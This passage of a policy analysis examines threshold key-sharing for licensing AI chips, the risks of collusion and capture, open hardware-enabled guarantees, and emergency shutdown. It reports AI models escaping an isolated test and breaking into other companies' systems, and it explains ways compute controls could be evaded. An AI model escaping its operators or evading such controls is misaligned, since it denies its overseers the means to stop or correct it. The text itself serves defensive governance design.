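Key-holders collude when they agree to misuse their shares. A holder is captured when an outsider directs it through law, money, threats or infiltration. In a common failure, one flaw affects several holders at once, for example through software they all use, and the holders may all be honest.

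### How one shared flaw changes the odds

In the earlier calculation, an attacker had a 5% chance of gaining control of each holder and about a 0.12% chance of getting the three it needed out of five. Now suppose that all five use the same signing software, and that there is also a 2% chance of a flaw in it that gives the attacker control of everyone. In the other 98% of cases, the attacker still has to win over three holders separately:

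0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0012 ≈ 0.021

The risk rises to about 2.1%, roughly 18 times what it was, and nearly all of it comes from the shared flaw. Adding holders hardly helps. In a 5-of-9 scheme, the chance of gaining five holders separately is about 0.003%, but the total risk is still 2.0%. Halving the chance of the flaw would help far more, cutting the risk in the 3-of-5 scheme to 1.1%.

Splitting the key is still worthwhile, since a single holder using the same software would face a risk of 6.9%. But splitting now reduces the risk about threefold, instead of more than fortyfold.

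The 2% is only an illustration, and nobody could measure the true figure for a group of states. But past cases show how easily people overlook this kind of dependence.

### Several keys under one owner

The Clipper chip, the US telephone encryption device of the 1990s, used a 2-of-2 scheme. The government split each chip's unique secret key into two halves, and neither half was any use without the other. On 4 February 1994 Attorney General Janet Reno named the two holders, according to the Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994). One was NIST, part of the Commerce Department, and the other was a division of the Treasury. An agency that wanted to listen to a call had to certify to both holders that it had legal authority for the wiretap.

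Splitting the keys between two departments was a reasonable defence against a corrupt official in one of them, but not against the government as a whole, because both departments answered to the president. The Attorney General, who chose the key-holders, was also in charge of the FBI, one of the agencies most likely to ask for keys.

NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) counts 298 comments from industry and individuals, nearly all hostile, though 225 came through a single campaign group. Some commenters argued that the government could not act as an independent holder of the keys. NIST replied that the technical benefits did not depend on who held them, which was true but did not answer the objection.

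The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) lists other possible holders, including courts, commercial firms and customers, and describes foreign governments as highly unlikely to buy a device with such an openly announced access feature. By early 1996 AT&T had sold only 10,000 to 15,000 telephones from the range that included Clipper models. Buyers had little reason to treat two US agencies as separate safeguards, although none of this shows that anyone misused the keys.

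A similar overlap cost hundreds of millions of dollars in the Ronin theft of 2022. Ronin is a blockchain network that Sky Mavis built for its game Axie Infinity. Moving money out of it required signatures from five of nine key-holders, called validators. Sky Mavis' *Back to Building* explains that the company ran four of the nine. In November 2021 the Axie DAO, an organisation linked to the game, let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf to help with a surge of users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission.

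Anyone who controlled Sky Mavis's systems therefore had all five signatures. On 23 March 2022 attackers took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a currency tied to the dollar. Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Developers ‘Made Some Trade-offs’ That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach* puts the loss at $625 million. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea's Lazarus Group. Sky Mavis promised to reimburse its users, partly with money from new investors.

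An auditor who checked only the list of key-holders in January 2022 would have concluded that Sky Mavis was one signature short of being able to act alone. A treaty's auditors would also need to check who may sign for whom, including under temporary or emergency arrangements.

After the theft, Sky Mavis said it would require eight of the nine signatures (Fortune, 2022) and add more validators. Any two holders could then block a withdrawal, whereas before it took five. As long as Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, it could block every withdrawal by itself.

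### Honest signers and a false display

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, required at least three people to approve any transfer from its main reserve. On 21 February 2025, the usual signers approved a transfer with their own keys. Rivas, Santos and Sanz explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (2025) that attackers had altered what the signers saw, so the signers unknowingly authorised a different transaction. Bybit lost more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ether, in what was then the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. The FBI blamed North Korea in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025).

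Nobody had colluded. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025), which promotes the signing software Bybit used, says outside reviewers found no weakness in the underlying contracts, the code that counts approvals. Requiring ten signers instead of three would probably have made no difference if all ten had relied on the same display.

Governments that jointly approve chip firmware could make the same mistake. Officials cannot read an update of several million bytes, so they would rely on a summary. If the vendor supplies both the update and the tool that summarises it, all the governments' approvals depend on one company. In the earlier five-state case, state A could then order its vendor to describe version 8 as a security fix without mentioning that it replaces the group's key.

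To prevent this, each state could have its own engineers examine the code and compute its hash on equipment that the vendor did not provide. The official would sign only if that hash matched the one on the signing device. This is slow and expensive, and smaller states might be tempted to rely on an ally's result, which would make them dependent on the ally instead of the vendor.

### Neutral institutions under outside control

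Two older institutions, Crypto AG and Swift, show why a reputation for neutrality is not enough when choosing a country or an international cooperative to hold a share and balance rival governments.

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments. Its founder, Boris Hagelin, reportedly reached an understanding with US intelligence in 1951 (National Security Archive, 2020). In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company for $5.75 million. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* reports that the agencies rigged the machines so they could read the messages, and that more than 120 countries became customers. The CIA stayed after the BND withdrew at the end of 1993.

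The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight delegation (GPDel) investigated after journalists revealed the operation in February 2020. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), found that Swiss intelligence had known since autumn 1993 that foreign services owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weak machines. The Swiss service did not tell its ministers. It began collecting technical details so that it could read the messages too, and later did so with American consent. Swiss federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 but had to stop without establishing who owned it.

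GPDel points out that companies in Switzerland benefit abroad from the country's neutral image, which gives foreign intelligence services a reason to hide behind them. Neutrality can therefore make an institution a more valuable target. GPDel also believes that Crypto AG never supplied weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could check the equipment and influence its design. Foreign customers who could not do this had to rely on the company's reputation.

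The affair involved collusion as well as capture. Two allied governments misused the same company for 23 years, and a third country's intelligence service later joined in. This suggests that a secret agreement among several key-holders may not leak quickly.

Outside pressure on Swift, the cooperative whose network carries payment messages between banks, has been much more open. About 2,400 shareholders from around the world elect its board of 25 directors. The central banks of the G-10, a group of mostly Western economies, oversee Swift. China's and Russia's central banks take part only in a wider forum that shares information about that oversight.

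Swift's headquarters are in Belgium, so it must obey EU law. In March 2012 an EU decision forced it to disconnect Iranian banks, which its chief executive called "an extraordinary and unprecedented step" in Swift (2012). It reconnected many of them in 2016 after the EU lifted sanctions. It also cut off Russian and Belarusian banks in 2022, and more Russian ones in 2025, to comply with EU rules.

In 2018 the United States and the EU made contradictory demands of Swift. The United States was restoring its own sanctions on Iran, and Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said Swift had to disconnect the banks Washington named "as soon as technologically feasible to avoid sanctions exposure", according to bne IntelliNews' *SWIFT suspends Iranian banks’ use of interbank transfer network*. The EU had tried to forbid Swift from complying. On 5 November Swift announced that it was suspending some Iranian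 banks. Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access to Messaging System* (2018) notes that Swift's statement mentioned only the stability and integrity of the global financial system.

Many people would not call the EU disconnections misuse, since elected governments ordered them publicly under published law. But Swift's worldwide ownership did not protect the banks it cut off. An international body that licensed chips would, like Swift, be subject to the law of the country where it had its headquarters. The 2018 case suggests that even that country may be unable to protect the body if it depends on a stronger power for things such as payments, equipment or staff visas.

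Companies can capture a key-holder too. Ansari warns that central control of computing power could let established AI firms capture the regulator and could be used to suppress academic and open-source research. A firm that could persuade the regulator to refuse licences to its competitors on safety grounds would not need to steal a key.

### An alliance with three of five shares

Suppose that A, B and C in the five-state case are allies, and D and E are their rivals. Each licence is for one named chip and needs three signatures, so the allies in effect control the shared key. They can license a forbidden training run in their own data centres, and they can stop D's and E's chips by refusing to renew their licences. D and E have only two shares between them, so they can neither issue a licence nor block one.

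Raising the threshold to four would give D and E some protection, because the alliance could not license its own chips unless at least one of them agreed. But the alliance could still refuse to license D's and E's chips.

The table assumes that B and C always follow A, and that an attacker has a 5% chance of controlling each of A, D and E.

| Arrangement | Chance that the attacker can sign | Chance that the attacker can block |
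|---|---|---|
| Five independent holders, 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| Alliance of three, 3-of-5 | 5% | 5% |
| Alliance of three, 4-of-5 | 0.5% | 5.2% |

With a threshold of three, the alliance makes splitting the key no safer than giving it to a single holder. A threshold of four makes forged approval ten times less likely but does not help prevent a shutdown.

These figures cover only attackers. Rival governments may also block licences for other reasons, such as a trade dispute or a border clash. If disputes led D and E to withhold licences in one year out of ten, the alliance's chips would have about a 41% chance of being stopped at least once in five years. The alliance could retaliate against D's and E's chips. Fear of retaliation might restrain both sides, but retaliation could also turn one refusal into a shutdown everywhere. The rivalry that makes secret favours between these governments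 unlikely may also keep them from agreeing on a routine renewal during a crisis.

Another option is to limit each alliance to two of the five shares, give the fifth to a neutral state, and require three shares to sign. Neither alliance could then sign or block alone. But the neutral state would decide every dispute between them, so both would have a strong reason to bribe, threaten or infiltrate it.

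Three neutral holders would be safer than one. Suppose two alliances held two shares each, three neutrals held one each, and four shares were needed to sign. One alliance acting without the other would have to win over two of the three neutrals. The two alliances could still sign together without any neutral, so smaller states would have no protection against a bargain between the great powers.

### Reducing dependence between holders

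Any design for shared control has to start by checking who can influence each key-holder. The parties could list who appoints each holder's leaders, funds it, supplies its equipment and can prosecute its staff. They could then apply the earlier test for shared control, counting these outsiders instead of the holders.

**Non-state holders.** A court, university or professional body may refuse a request that a ministry would grant. But a government can often compel institutions on its own territory, so giving shares to three universities in one country may add little protection beyond the share its government holds. Non-state holders help most when they are in different jurisdictions and have their own income. They are easier to intimidate than a state and have less to spend on security.

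**Key-holders can reduce the risk of forgery by using different hardware and software.** With a threshold of three, if five holders use only two signing products, at least three of them must share one, and a flaw in that product could be enough to forge a licence. Avoiding this takes at least three products, with no more than two holders on each. If each product independently has a 2% chance of a serious flaw, this arrangement lowers the overall risk from 2.1% to about 0.8%, and five products would lower it to about 0.3%. The real benefit would be smaller, because products from different companies often contain the same chips or code.

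**Public logs.** A log of every signature, with the names of the holders who approved it, would make an exemption harder to hide, but only if someone reads the log. The Ronin withdrawals were on a public blockchain, but Sky Mavis had no proper system for monitoring large outflows and took six days to notice them. The log should also record each licence request and how every holder answered, because holders can abuse their power by refusing to sign, which leaves no signature. Harack and colleagues recommend combining imperfect verification tools to offset each other's weaknesses. For example, inspectors could compare the number of licences in the log with the number of chips they find running.

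Rotating the institutions that hold shares every few years would give an outsider less time to benefit from capturing one. It would do little against an intelligence service patient enough to infiltrate the next holder too, and each change creates a chance to install a friendly candidate. Permissions to sign for someone else should expire automatically. That would have left the Ronin attackers one signature short of the number they needed.

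The parties could fine or expel a key-holder that misused its share. But a holder under pressure will compare the penalty for giving in with the penalty for resisting. Swift gave in to US pressure in 2018 although the EU had tried to forbid compliance, presumably because it feared US sanctions more. A treaty could help by promising to compensate a holder that suffers for refusing an improper order, but the compensation would have to be very large to offset losing access to the American market.

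The agreement could include a **right of exit**. A state that believed others had captured the scheme could give, say, six months' notice and then run its chips without the group's licences. This would limit how long a captured group could coerce it, and the notice would warn the other parties. However, a state that planned to break the agreement could also use this right to leave first.

Leaving would not help a state whose chips the group stopped during the six-month notice period, unless the group had to issue licences for that period in advance. Advance licences, however, would allow time for many forbidden training runs. If leaving required the group's signature, a captured group could refuse to sign. The chip would instead have to count down the notice period itself, using a clock that its owner could not alter and firmware that the vendor could not secretly replace.

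## Open and auditable designs, including flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A state that holds a share of a licence key, or relies on a clock in the chip to let it leave an agreement, still has to trust that the chip works as its designers describe. With Nvidia's chips, it would mostly have to trust the company, because the GPU's firmware and circuits are secret. If designers publish the designs of both, rival states and ordinary owners can check that a governance mechanism enforces the agreed ruleset and has no other functions, such as responding to a hidden key.

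Publishing a design doesn't prove that a particular chip follows it. An owner needs separate evidence for four claims:

| Claim | Main evidence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The source code is sound | Review, testing and mathematical proof | Reviewers miss a flaw, or prove the wrong thing |
| The installed firmware comes from that code | Reproducible builds and attestation | The chip sends a false report |
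| The silicon matches the published design | Taking apart a random sample | The altered chips are not in the sample |
| No later update changes this | Shared approval and a public log of releases | The approvers agree to a bad update, or nobody reads the log |

### Sound source code

Publishing code helps only if competent people read it. The Heartbleed flaw let attackers read passwords and keys from the memory of web servers. It was in a widely used open-source encryption library for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014.

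Formal verification offers stronger evidence than reading the code, because a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025) cites HACMS, a 2013–2017 project of the US military research agency DARPA, as evidence that software without exploitable bugs is possible. In one test, expert attackers who already controlled part of an uncrewed helicopter's computer failed to break out of that part.

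But the specification itself can be wrong. For example, it might require three valid signatures for an update but not three different signers. One state could then sign three times, and the verified code would accept the update. The sample code in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* avoids this mistake by skipping duplicate signers.

### From source code to installed firmware

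A chip runs a file that a compiler produces from source code, and someone can tamper with that file during compilation. In 2020, intruders at the software company SolarWinds altered its product while the company's servers were compiling it. The stored source code was unchanged, but SolarWinds signed the altered program and shipped it to as many as 18,000 customers.

A reproducible build makes this kind of tampering detectable. The developers remove incidental differences, such as the date and time that many compilers write into their output, so that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same file. Several parties can then compile the code on their own machines and compare hashes.

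In the five-state case, B's engineers would compile version 8 themselves and check that the hash of their file matched the hash of the vendor's. If it did, they would know that B's chips would run the source code they had compiled, including the line that replaces the group's key. The vendor's signature would also be valid for B's own copy, because the two files would be identical. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues similarly suggest that owners could compile their firmware updates from open source code.

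A compromised compiler could put the same back door in everyone's copy, as the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed in 1984. Checking the compiler against an unrelated one reduces this danger.

Attestation must then show that the chip loaded the file. With a reproducible build, a foreign government could compute the approved hashes itself instead of relying on the vendor's list, as it must with an H100. The vendor could still certify an identity key that belongs to no chip, as in the five-state case. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that every party monitoring the factory publish its own table of the chips' public keys, so that anyone can compare them. A false key would appear in only one table.

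### A public log of releases

A chip's firmware may change after the chip has passed every check. The main protection is to require several states to approve each update. A public log of updates also makes secret releases harder.

Firmware releases could be recorded in a public log modeled on Certificate Transparency, a system of logs for website certificates that Google engineers developed after the DigiNotar break-in. Entries can be added but not removed. The log combines the hashes of all its entries into one hash, so any change to an old entry alters the result. A chip can confirm that a firmware release is in a log of 1,000 releases by checking about ten hashes, or 320 bytes. The chip would reject any firmware that arrived without this proof.

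Apple uses a similar arrangement for Private Cloud Compute, its AI service. An iPhone sends data only to servers whose attested software appears in a public log. Google publishes a log of the system software for its Pixel phones.

With such a rule, state A could not secretly install version 7 in its own data centres. It would have to publish the release, and the other four states could ask what it was for. A dishonest log operator might show A's chips one copy of the log and everyone else a different one, so independent witnesses need to compare copies and sign the one they have seen. The vendor must also be unable to remove the log check on its own, or version 7 could leave it out.

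### OpenTitan and Caliptra

OpenTitan is an open root of trust, a complete security chip whose design anyone can download. Some parts, including the flash memory and analogue circuits, still use suppliers' closed designs. Google announced the project in 2019, and lowRISC, a British non-profit, manages it. In February 2025 Google said that the Taiwanese firm Nuvoton had begun making production chips, which Nuvoton markets for Chromebook laptops.

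Caliptra, by contrast, is a block of circuitry that a company builds into a larger processor. Its first full release came in 2024. It is meant for data-centre chips, including GPUs, which makes it the more obvious starting point for AI hardware. But only the block's own design is open, so the rest of the GPU can still contain a secret circuit that bypasses it.

Nvidia's GPUs reportedly each contain 10 to 40 small processor cores that use RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions, though Nvidia's designs for them are closed. According to a description quoted in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the GPU System Processor, which uses some of these cores, "has full access to everything in the GPU". *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* recommends encouraging Nvidia to publish the design of this processor.

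### How a flexHEG checks the chip's work

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) would open only the part that enforces the rules, so the AI chip's own design could stay secret. Dalrymple developed the original concept. The 2024 design by Petrie and colleagues adds a small, open-source processor to the AI chip's enclosure. This processor, which the 2025 papers call the guarantee processor, can monitor, encrypt or block everything that enters or leaves the chip.

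The guarantee processor could be part of the AI chip or a separate component. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* favours putting it in the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster, because other companies can make replacement cards without Nvidia's help. But a network card can monitor only the data that passes through it. To check work inside the server, it would have to read the AI chip's memory over a connection that a skilled attacker might falsify.

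Suppose the ruleset limits any training run to 10^26 operations. No single chip comes near that number, so the guarantee processors have to add up the work of the whole cluster:

1. Each guarantee processor counts the operations its own chip performs.
2. When a chip sends a result to another, the guarantee processor attaches a log listing every chip that contributed and how many operations each performed.
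3. The receiving processor merges this log with its own, keeping the higher figure for each chip.
4. If the total would exceed the limit, the processor blocks the operation.

Listing each chip separately prevents double counting. Suppose chip 1 performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip 2, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, chip 1 would receive 3,000, add its own 2,000 again and get 5,000. The separate entries, 2,000 and 1,000, give the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the log takes about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data the chips already exchange.

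A developer might try to cheat by saving the model at the end of one run and loading it into a new run as if it were ordinary training data. One defence is to delay the loading of large amounts of outside data by three months unless an auditor has inspected it. Reaching 10^27 operations through ten successive runs would then take more than two years.

The guarantee processor also has to check that the AI chip did the calculations it reported, which it can do by repeating a small random share of them. The proposed processor would have about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip. If it rechecked one calculation in 192, an owner who falsified 1,000 calculations would have about a 0.5% chance of going undetected.

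### Keeping the workload private

The chips do the checking, so a developer does not have to show anyone its model or data. The guarantee processors can reduce their detailed records to one signed statement, such as "this model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train". If the chips enforce the limit themselves, they may not have to report anything.

Zero-knowledge proofs could in theory provide the same privacy without new hardware, but IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls them "egregiously expensive" for AI. Encryption between chips takes much less computing power. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that protecting all traffic on an H100's fastest links would use about 3% of the chip's computing power.

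Local checks work only for rules about the computation itself. A chip searching software for security holes performs the same computation whether its user wants to repair them or exploit them. A developer could also get around a limit by splitting a large system into several smaller models that each stay under it, at some loss of quality.

Expectations of privacy have fallen since the first proposals. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) said that local checking would remove the need for chip registries, location checks and even human inspections. A year later, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concluded that early versions would probably need occasional physical inspections, and therefore a registry of each device's owner and location. That registry could be used for the intelligence purposes described earlier.

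### Updates and voluntary commitments

Petrie and colleagues suggest making up-to-date devices incompatible with outdated ones, as a milder alternative to chips that stop unless their owners install each new ruleset. An owner could then keep an old ruleset but might be unable to join a large cluster or receive some frontier models. The researchers doubt that this would be enough to keep the system effective.

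The 2025 papers focus more on designs without forced updates. In one design, owners bind their own chips to a ruleset for a fixed period. They cannot cancel the commitment early, and others can verify it. Two rival states could each bind their chips for a year if the other did the same, and renew well before the year ended. Neither would need a key that worked on the other's chips. Because either state could let its commitment lapse, this design restrains them less than a permanent ruleset would, but it also threatens the owner much less.

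### The enclosure

The enclosure has to stop an owner from bypassing the guarantee processor. Drilling through its walls changes the electrical properties of a fine mesh of conductors inside them, and other sensors detect radiation, lasers or sudden changes in temperature or voltage. A battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off. Besides erasing its keys after a break-in, the enclosure could destroy the chip by permanently altering thousands of tiny switches, applying too high a voltage or igniting a thin layer of reactive material.

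Companies already sell sealed security modules of this kind, but an AI chip is harder to enclose. A Blackwell GPU gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure has to let air or liquid through without leaving an opening for tampering tools.

Sealed enclosures also make repairs harder. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. If each enclosure held one chip, staff could replace a faulty unit without opening it. A larger enclosure would be easier to design, but if one chip inside broke, staff might have to open the enclosure or do without that chip. Spare chips could be sealed in from the start, at extra cost.

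### Inspecting the silicon

Even a perfect enclosure doesn't help if the factory put a processor inside that differs from the published design. Inspectors can check only a sample of chips, because comparing a chip's circuits with the design destroys the chip.

Suppose a factory secretly altered 1% of the chips in a large delivery. Each randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of being genuine, so the chance that 300 in a row are genuine is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Inspectors who open 300 chips therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. The number they need to open depends mainly on the share altered, so 300 is enough for a delivery of 100,000 or a million.

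If the factory altered fewer chips, sampling becomes much less effective. These figures are for a delivery of 100,000:

| Altered chips | Chance that opening 300 finds one | Chips to open for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | About 300 |
| 100 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 10 | 3% | About 26,000 |

The table assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip they open. If they recognised only half, the 95% in the first row would fall to 78%.

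A spy who knew where chips were going could need to alter only ten of them. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden described US intelligence staff intercepting network equipment on its way to chosen customers and installing surveillance tools. Distributing chips randomly among buyers makes it harder for a factory to target one buyer, but does not prevent interception once the buyers are known. A buyer could instead concentrate its inspections on its most sensitive machines. If ten of a defence ministry's 200 chips had been altered, opening 50 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, but the ministry would lose a quarter of its chips.

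A few altered chips are too slow to train a forbidden model, but in a flexHEG system they could help hide one. An altered guarantee processor could accept a model that had already used up its limit and pass it on with a nearly empty log. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes, which a fast network card can transfer in about 20 seconds. Silicon inspections therefore have to be combined with other checks, such as comparing a data centre's reported computing time with its electricity use.

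A separate guarantee processor makes sampling cheaper, because inspectors can destroy small, simple chips instead of GPUs. However, Petrie and colleagues note that someone could divert AI chips before anyone installs the processor, unless the factory makes each AI chip unable to run without its paired processor.

Designers can also reduce their dependence on any one factory. Three guarantee processors from different manufacturers could run the same instructions and act on a majority vote, so that a single altered processor couldn't determine the result. Designers could also use an FPGA, whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. Its regular structure is easier to inspect, and the manufacturer can't know in advance where the important logic will be.

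### Prototypes and funding

In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported that a proof of concept was being developed from off-the-shelf parts, with open hardware and software. Each unit was to cost less than $5,000, mostly for the AI processor, and was not meant to satisfy all the security requirements. By April 2025, there was a flexHEG prototype that used detailed power measurements. These can help show what kind of work a chip is doing, but doing so is far simpler than tracking a training run across a cluster.

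The largest known round of grants for flexHEG research came in late 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists recommended grants totalling $4.1 million, of which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn was to provide $2.7 million. The engineering firm Amodo Design was to receive $1.2 million, and two projects at the company Earendil were to receive $1.3 million. Most of the rest was for TamperSec, which works on physical security, and for American universities. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the 2025 papers.

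This is a small sum for the task. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that a working version for leading AI chips would cost $10 million to $100 million. Its plan includes 10 to 40 person-years to design the guarantee processor and leaves attack tests on the enclosure and the complete system for later. In June 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* still called flexHEGs "conceptual hardware modules". So far, there is much stronger evidence for the individual parts, such as signed updates and tamper sensors, than for the complete system.

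### Attackers, cost and delay

A major state might defeat the enclosure with equipment that no company has. Only four products, from IBM and Private Machines, held the highest US security rating for such modules in early 2025. Nobody has publicly broken them, but researchers broke an older IBM model. No public test shows whether the current ones would withstand an attack by a state. A state that helped to design the flexHEG could also leave a subtle weakness in it, such as an enclosure that one kind of laser can defeat.

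Tamper evidence partly answers this objection, because a state cheating in secret would have to open thousands of enclosures without leaving marks or alerting a whistleblower. If a state broke the agreement openly, the chips would have to destroy themselves before its engineers learned how to prevent it.

Openness might make the engineers' work easier. The standard argument in cryptography is that a good system stays secure even if the attacker knows everything except the key, and that publishing the design lets friendly experts find the flaws first. The argument is weaker for physical defences, since an attacker can use a published map of the sensors to choose where to drill. This may be why the makers of the four certified modules publish so little about their physical defences.

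Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, tried the open approach with its RP2350 chip by offering a prize to anyone who could extract a secret from it. In January 2025 it announced four successful attacks. It later released a revised chip with fixes, but it could not repair weaknesses in the silicon of chips already sold. A sensible compromise for a flexHEG would be to publish everything that could carry a hidden command and show the details of the tamper sensors only to experts from the participating states. Ordinary owners would then have to rely on those experts to assess the sensors.

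Cost is probably a smaller obstacle than time. The 2025 designers regard a price increase of 1–2% as acceptable in typical cases and 5% if regulations require the device. But they estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to add a flexHEG to all leading designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If chipmakers started in January 2027, the new chips would displace the old ones at some point from about late 2030 to late 2034. Adding components to existing servers might take two to four years. Both approaches are too slow for the designers' target of large-scale deployment by 2027, which they chose because the data centres of the late 2020s may still be in use when AI becomes much more powerful.

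### Who may change the rules

An open design shows whose signatures the chip accepts and how many it needs. The chip's owner, a single government or a group of states could control the same published flexHEG, depending on which public keys the factory installs. Even if reviewers confirmed that the code was flawless, the build reproducible and the silicon genuine, one ministry might still control the chip.

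If the list of approvers gave three of five shares to A and its allies, D's engineers could see that in the source code. D could then object before buying the chips, but seeing the list would not give it a veto. Once the chips are installed, D can learn from the public log that the alliance has approved a harsher ruleset, but it can refuse that ruleset only if the design allows owners to refuse updates.

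## Emergency disablement: speed against checks

Many protections against abuse, such as adding key-holders or letting owners store licences, also slow down an emergency shutdown, which is useless if it comes too late. Anyone who reads a flexHEG's source code can see how many signatures it takes to stop a chip, but not how long governments would take to provide them.

The case for fast disablement rests on three kinds of emergency: an AI system acting outside its operators' control, someone running a stolen model, and an open breach of an agreement.

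### How fast each emergency moves

AI systems have already escaped their operators' control. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models that got out of an isolated test in July 2026 and broke into another company's systems. ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) covers a similar disclosure by Anthropic.

Such a system may need to be stopped within minutes or hours of being noticed, before it spreads to more machines. Its operator can usually do this fastest, by cutting the power or the network connection. Remote disablement would matter if the operator refused, or if the system had reached chips the operator didn't own.

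A stolen model is harder to find. A trillion-parameter model fits in the memory of 25 H100s, so the key-holders might have to find a few dozen chips among millions. If the search took weeks, an extra day to collect signatures would hardly matter. The thief could also keep a copy and start again on other chips.

An open breach has a clearer deadline. 100,000 H100s need 12 days to perform 10^26 operations, while a million need about 28 hours. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect violators to act covertly, for instance by spreading a training run over many sites. Proving a hidden breach would probably take weeks, which leaves time for a full vote. Great speed is therefore needed mainly for runaway AI systems and for open breaches that use very large clusters.

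### Letting licences run out

Suppose each licence lasts for time T, chips renew only at expiry, and the expiry dates are spread evenly across that period. If the issuer stops renewing licences, a fraction t/T of the chips will have stopped working after time t, and all of them will have stopped by time T.

| Licence length | Half the chips stop by | All stop by | Renewals a day for 100,000 chips |
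|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2.4 million |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 100,000 |
| 1 week | 3.5 days | 7 days | About 14,000 |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | About 3,300 |

As their weekly licences expired, 100,000 H100s could still do the equivalent of 3.5 days' work at full capacity, or about 3 × 10^25 operations. An owner who expected a shutdown could renew every weekly licence daily, which would keep all its chips running for at least six days after renewals stopped.

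Hourly licences would disable chips much faster in an emergency, but they would also stop chips just as quickly if the issuer broke down. An issuer that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If those hours came in one failure, every compliant chip would stop within the first hour and stay idle for about eight more. Chips with weekly licences, renewed a day early, would keep running throughout the failure. Chips whose owners had broken the lock would keep running with either type of licence.

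Pairing weekly licences with a stop command avoids this choice for chips that stay connected.

### Collecting signatures

A blocking group can let licences lapse by not signing, but a stop command needs signatures, and the holders must look at the evidence before signing.

ZKsync, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, has a small security council of experts who can freeze the network without waiting for a vote of token-holders. In a drill in December 2024, eight of nine teams acknowledged the alarm within two minutes, according to *ZIP-2 — Security Council Response Time Test-Run*. The council needed three signatures and had five within 25 minutes, despite problems with the signing website.

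That readiness costs money. ZKsync Security Council (2025) reports a one-year budget of about $1.1 million, 80% of it for paying signers. The required response times have become longer. At first, four of the twelve members had to respond within 15 minutes. From August 2025 the strictest limit was an hour, and a later proposal, *Update ZKsync Security Council Parameters*, gives a six-hour limit and recommends lower pay.

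Governments would be slower than on-call security firms. Officials would have to consult lawyers and perhaps a minister, and rival governments would doubt each other's evidence. Suppose inspectors discover a forbidden run on day 2, the governments take three days to agree, and each chip's licence lasts a week. If the owner renewed every licence just before the decision, 100,000 H100s would keep running until day 12 and finish the run. If renewals were staggered, the chips would complete about three-quarters of the run.

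### What the checks cost

An agreement can require several checks on a shutdown, but not all of them have to come first.

| Check | Delay if it comes before the shutdown | A faster version |
|---|---|---|
| More signatures | Minutes for experts on call, perhaps days for governments | Let a few holders act provisionally |
| Published reason | Hours, or longer if publication would help an attacker | Give a court the reason now and publish it later |
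| Judicial review | Hours for a simple order, weeks for a full hearing | Review the shutdown afterwards |
| Notice to hospitals and other critical users | Hours to days | Give them separate licences in advance |
| Compensation | None | Set up a fund in advance |

**Publishing a reason** can tip off attackers. ZKsync Security Council's *Notice of 2026 Instant Upgrades* (2026) gives this as the reason the council made five preventive software changes that year without the usual vote. The council also declined to publish detailed reports afterwards. That may have been wise, but a key-holder could make the same argument to hide misconduct. Key-holders could instead give a court the full reason immediately and publish its hash, so that nobody could rewrite it unnoticed before a fixed release date.

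Judicial review after a shutdown is useful only if the court can get the chips running again. The court therefore needs its own key if the key-holders can ignore its order.

Warning hospitals before a shutdown would probably alert the offender too. Giving hospitals separate licences would avoid this problem, but the offender could then hide its work on the exempt chips. A thousand exempt H100s would be far too slow to train a frontier model, but 25 would be enough to run a stolen trillion-parameter model.

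Compensation does not itself delay a pause. At a rental price of $2 an hour per chip, idling 100,000 chips for three days would cost $14.4 million, not counting their users' losses. States that must pay for the pauses they call may hesitate in a real emergency. A common fund would reduce that risk but also make a careless pause cheaper for them.

### A short pause that lapses

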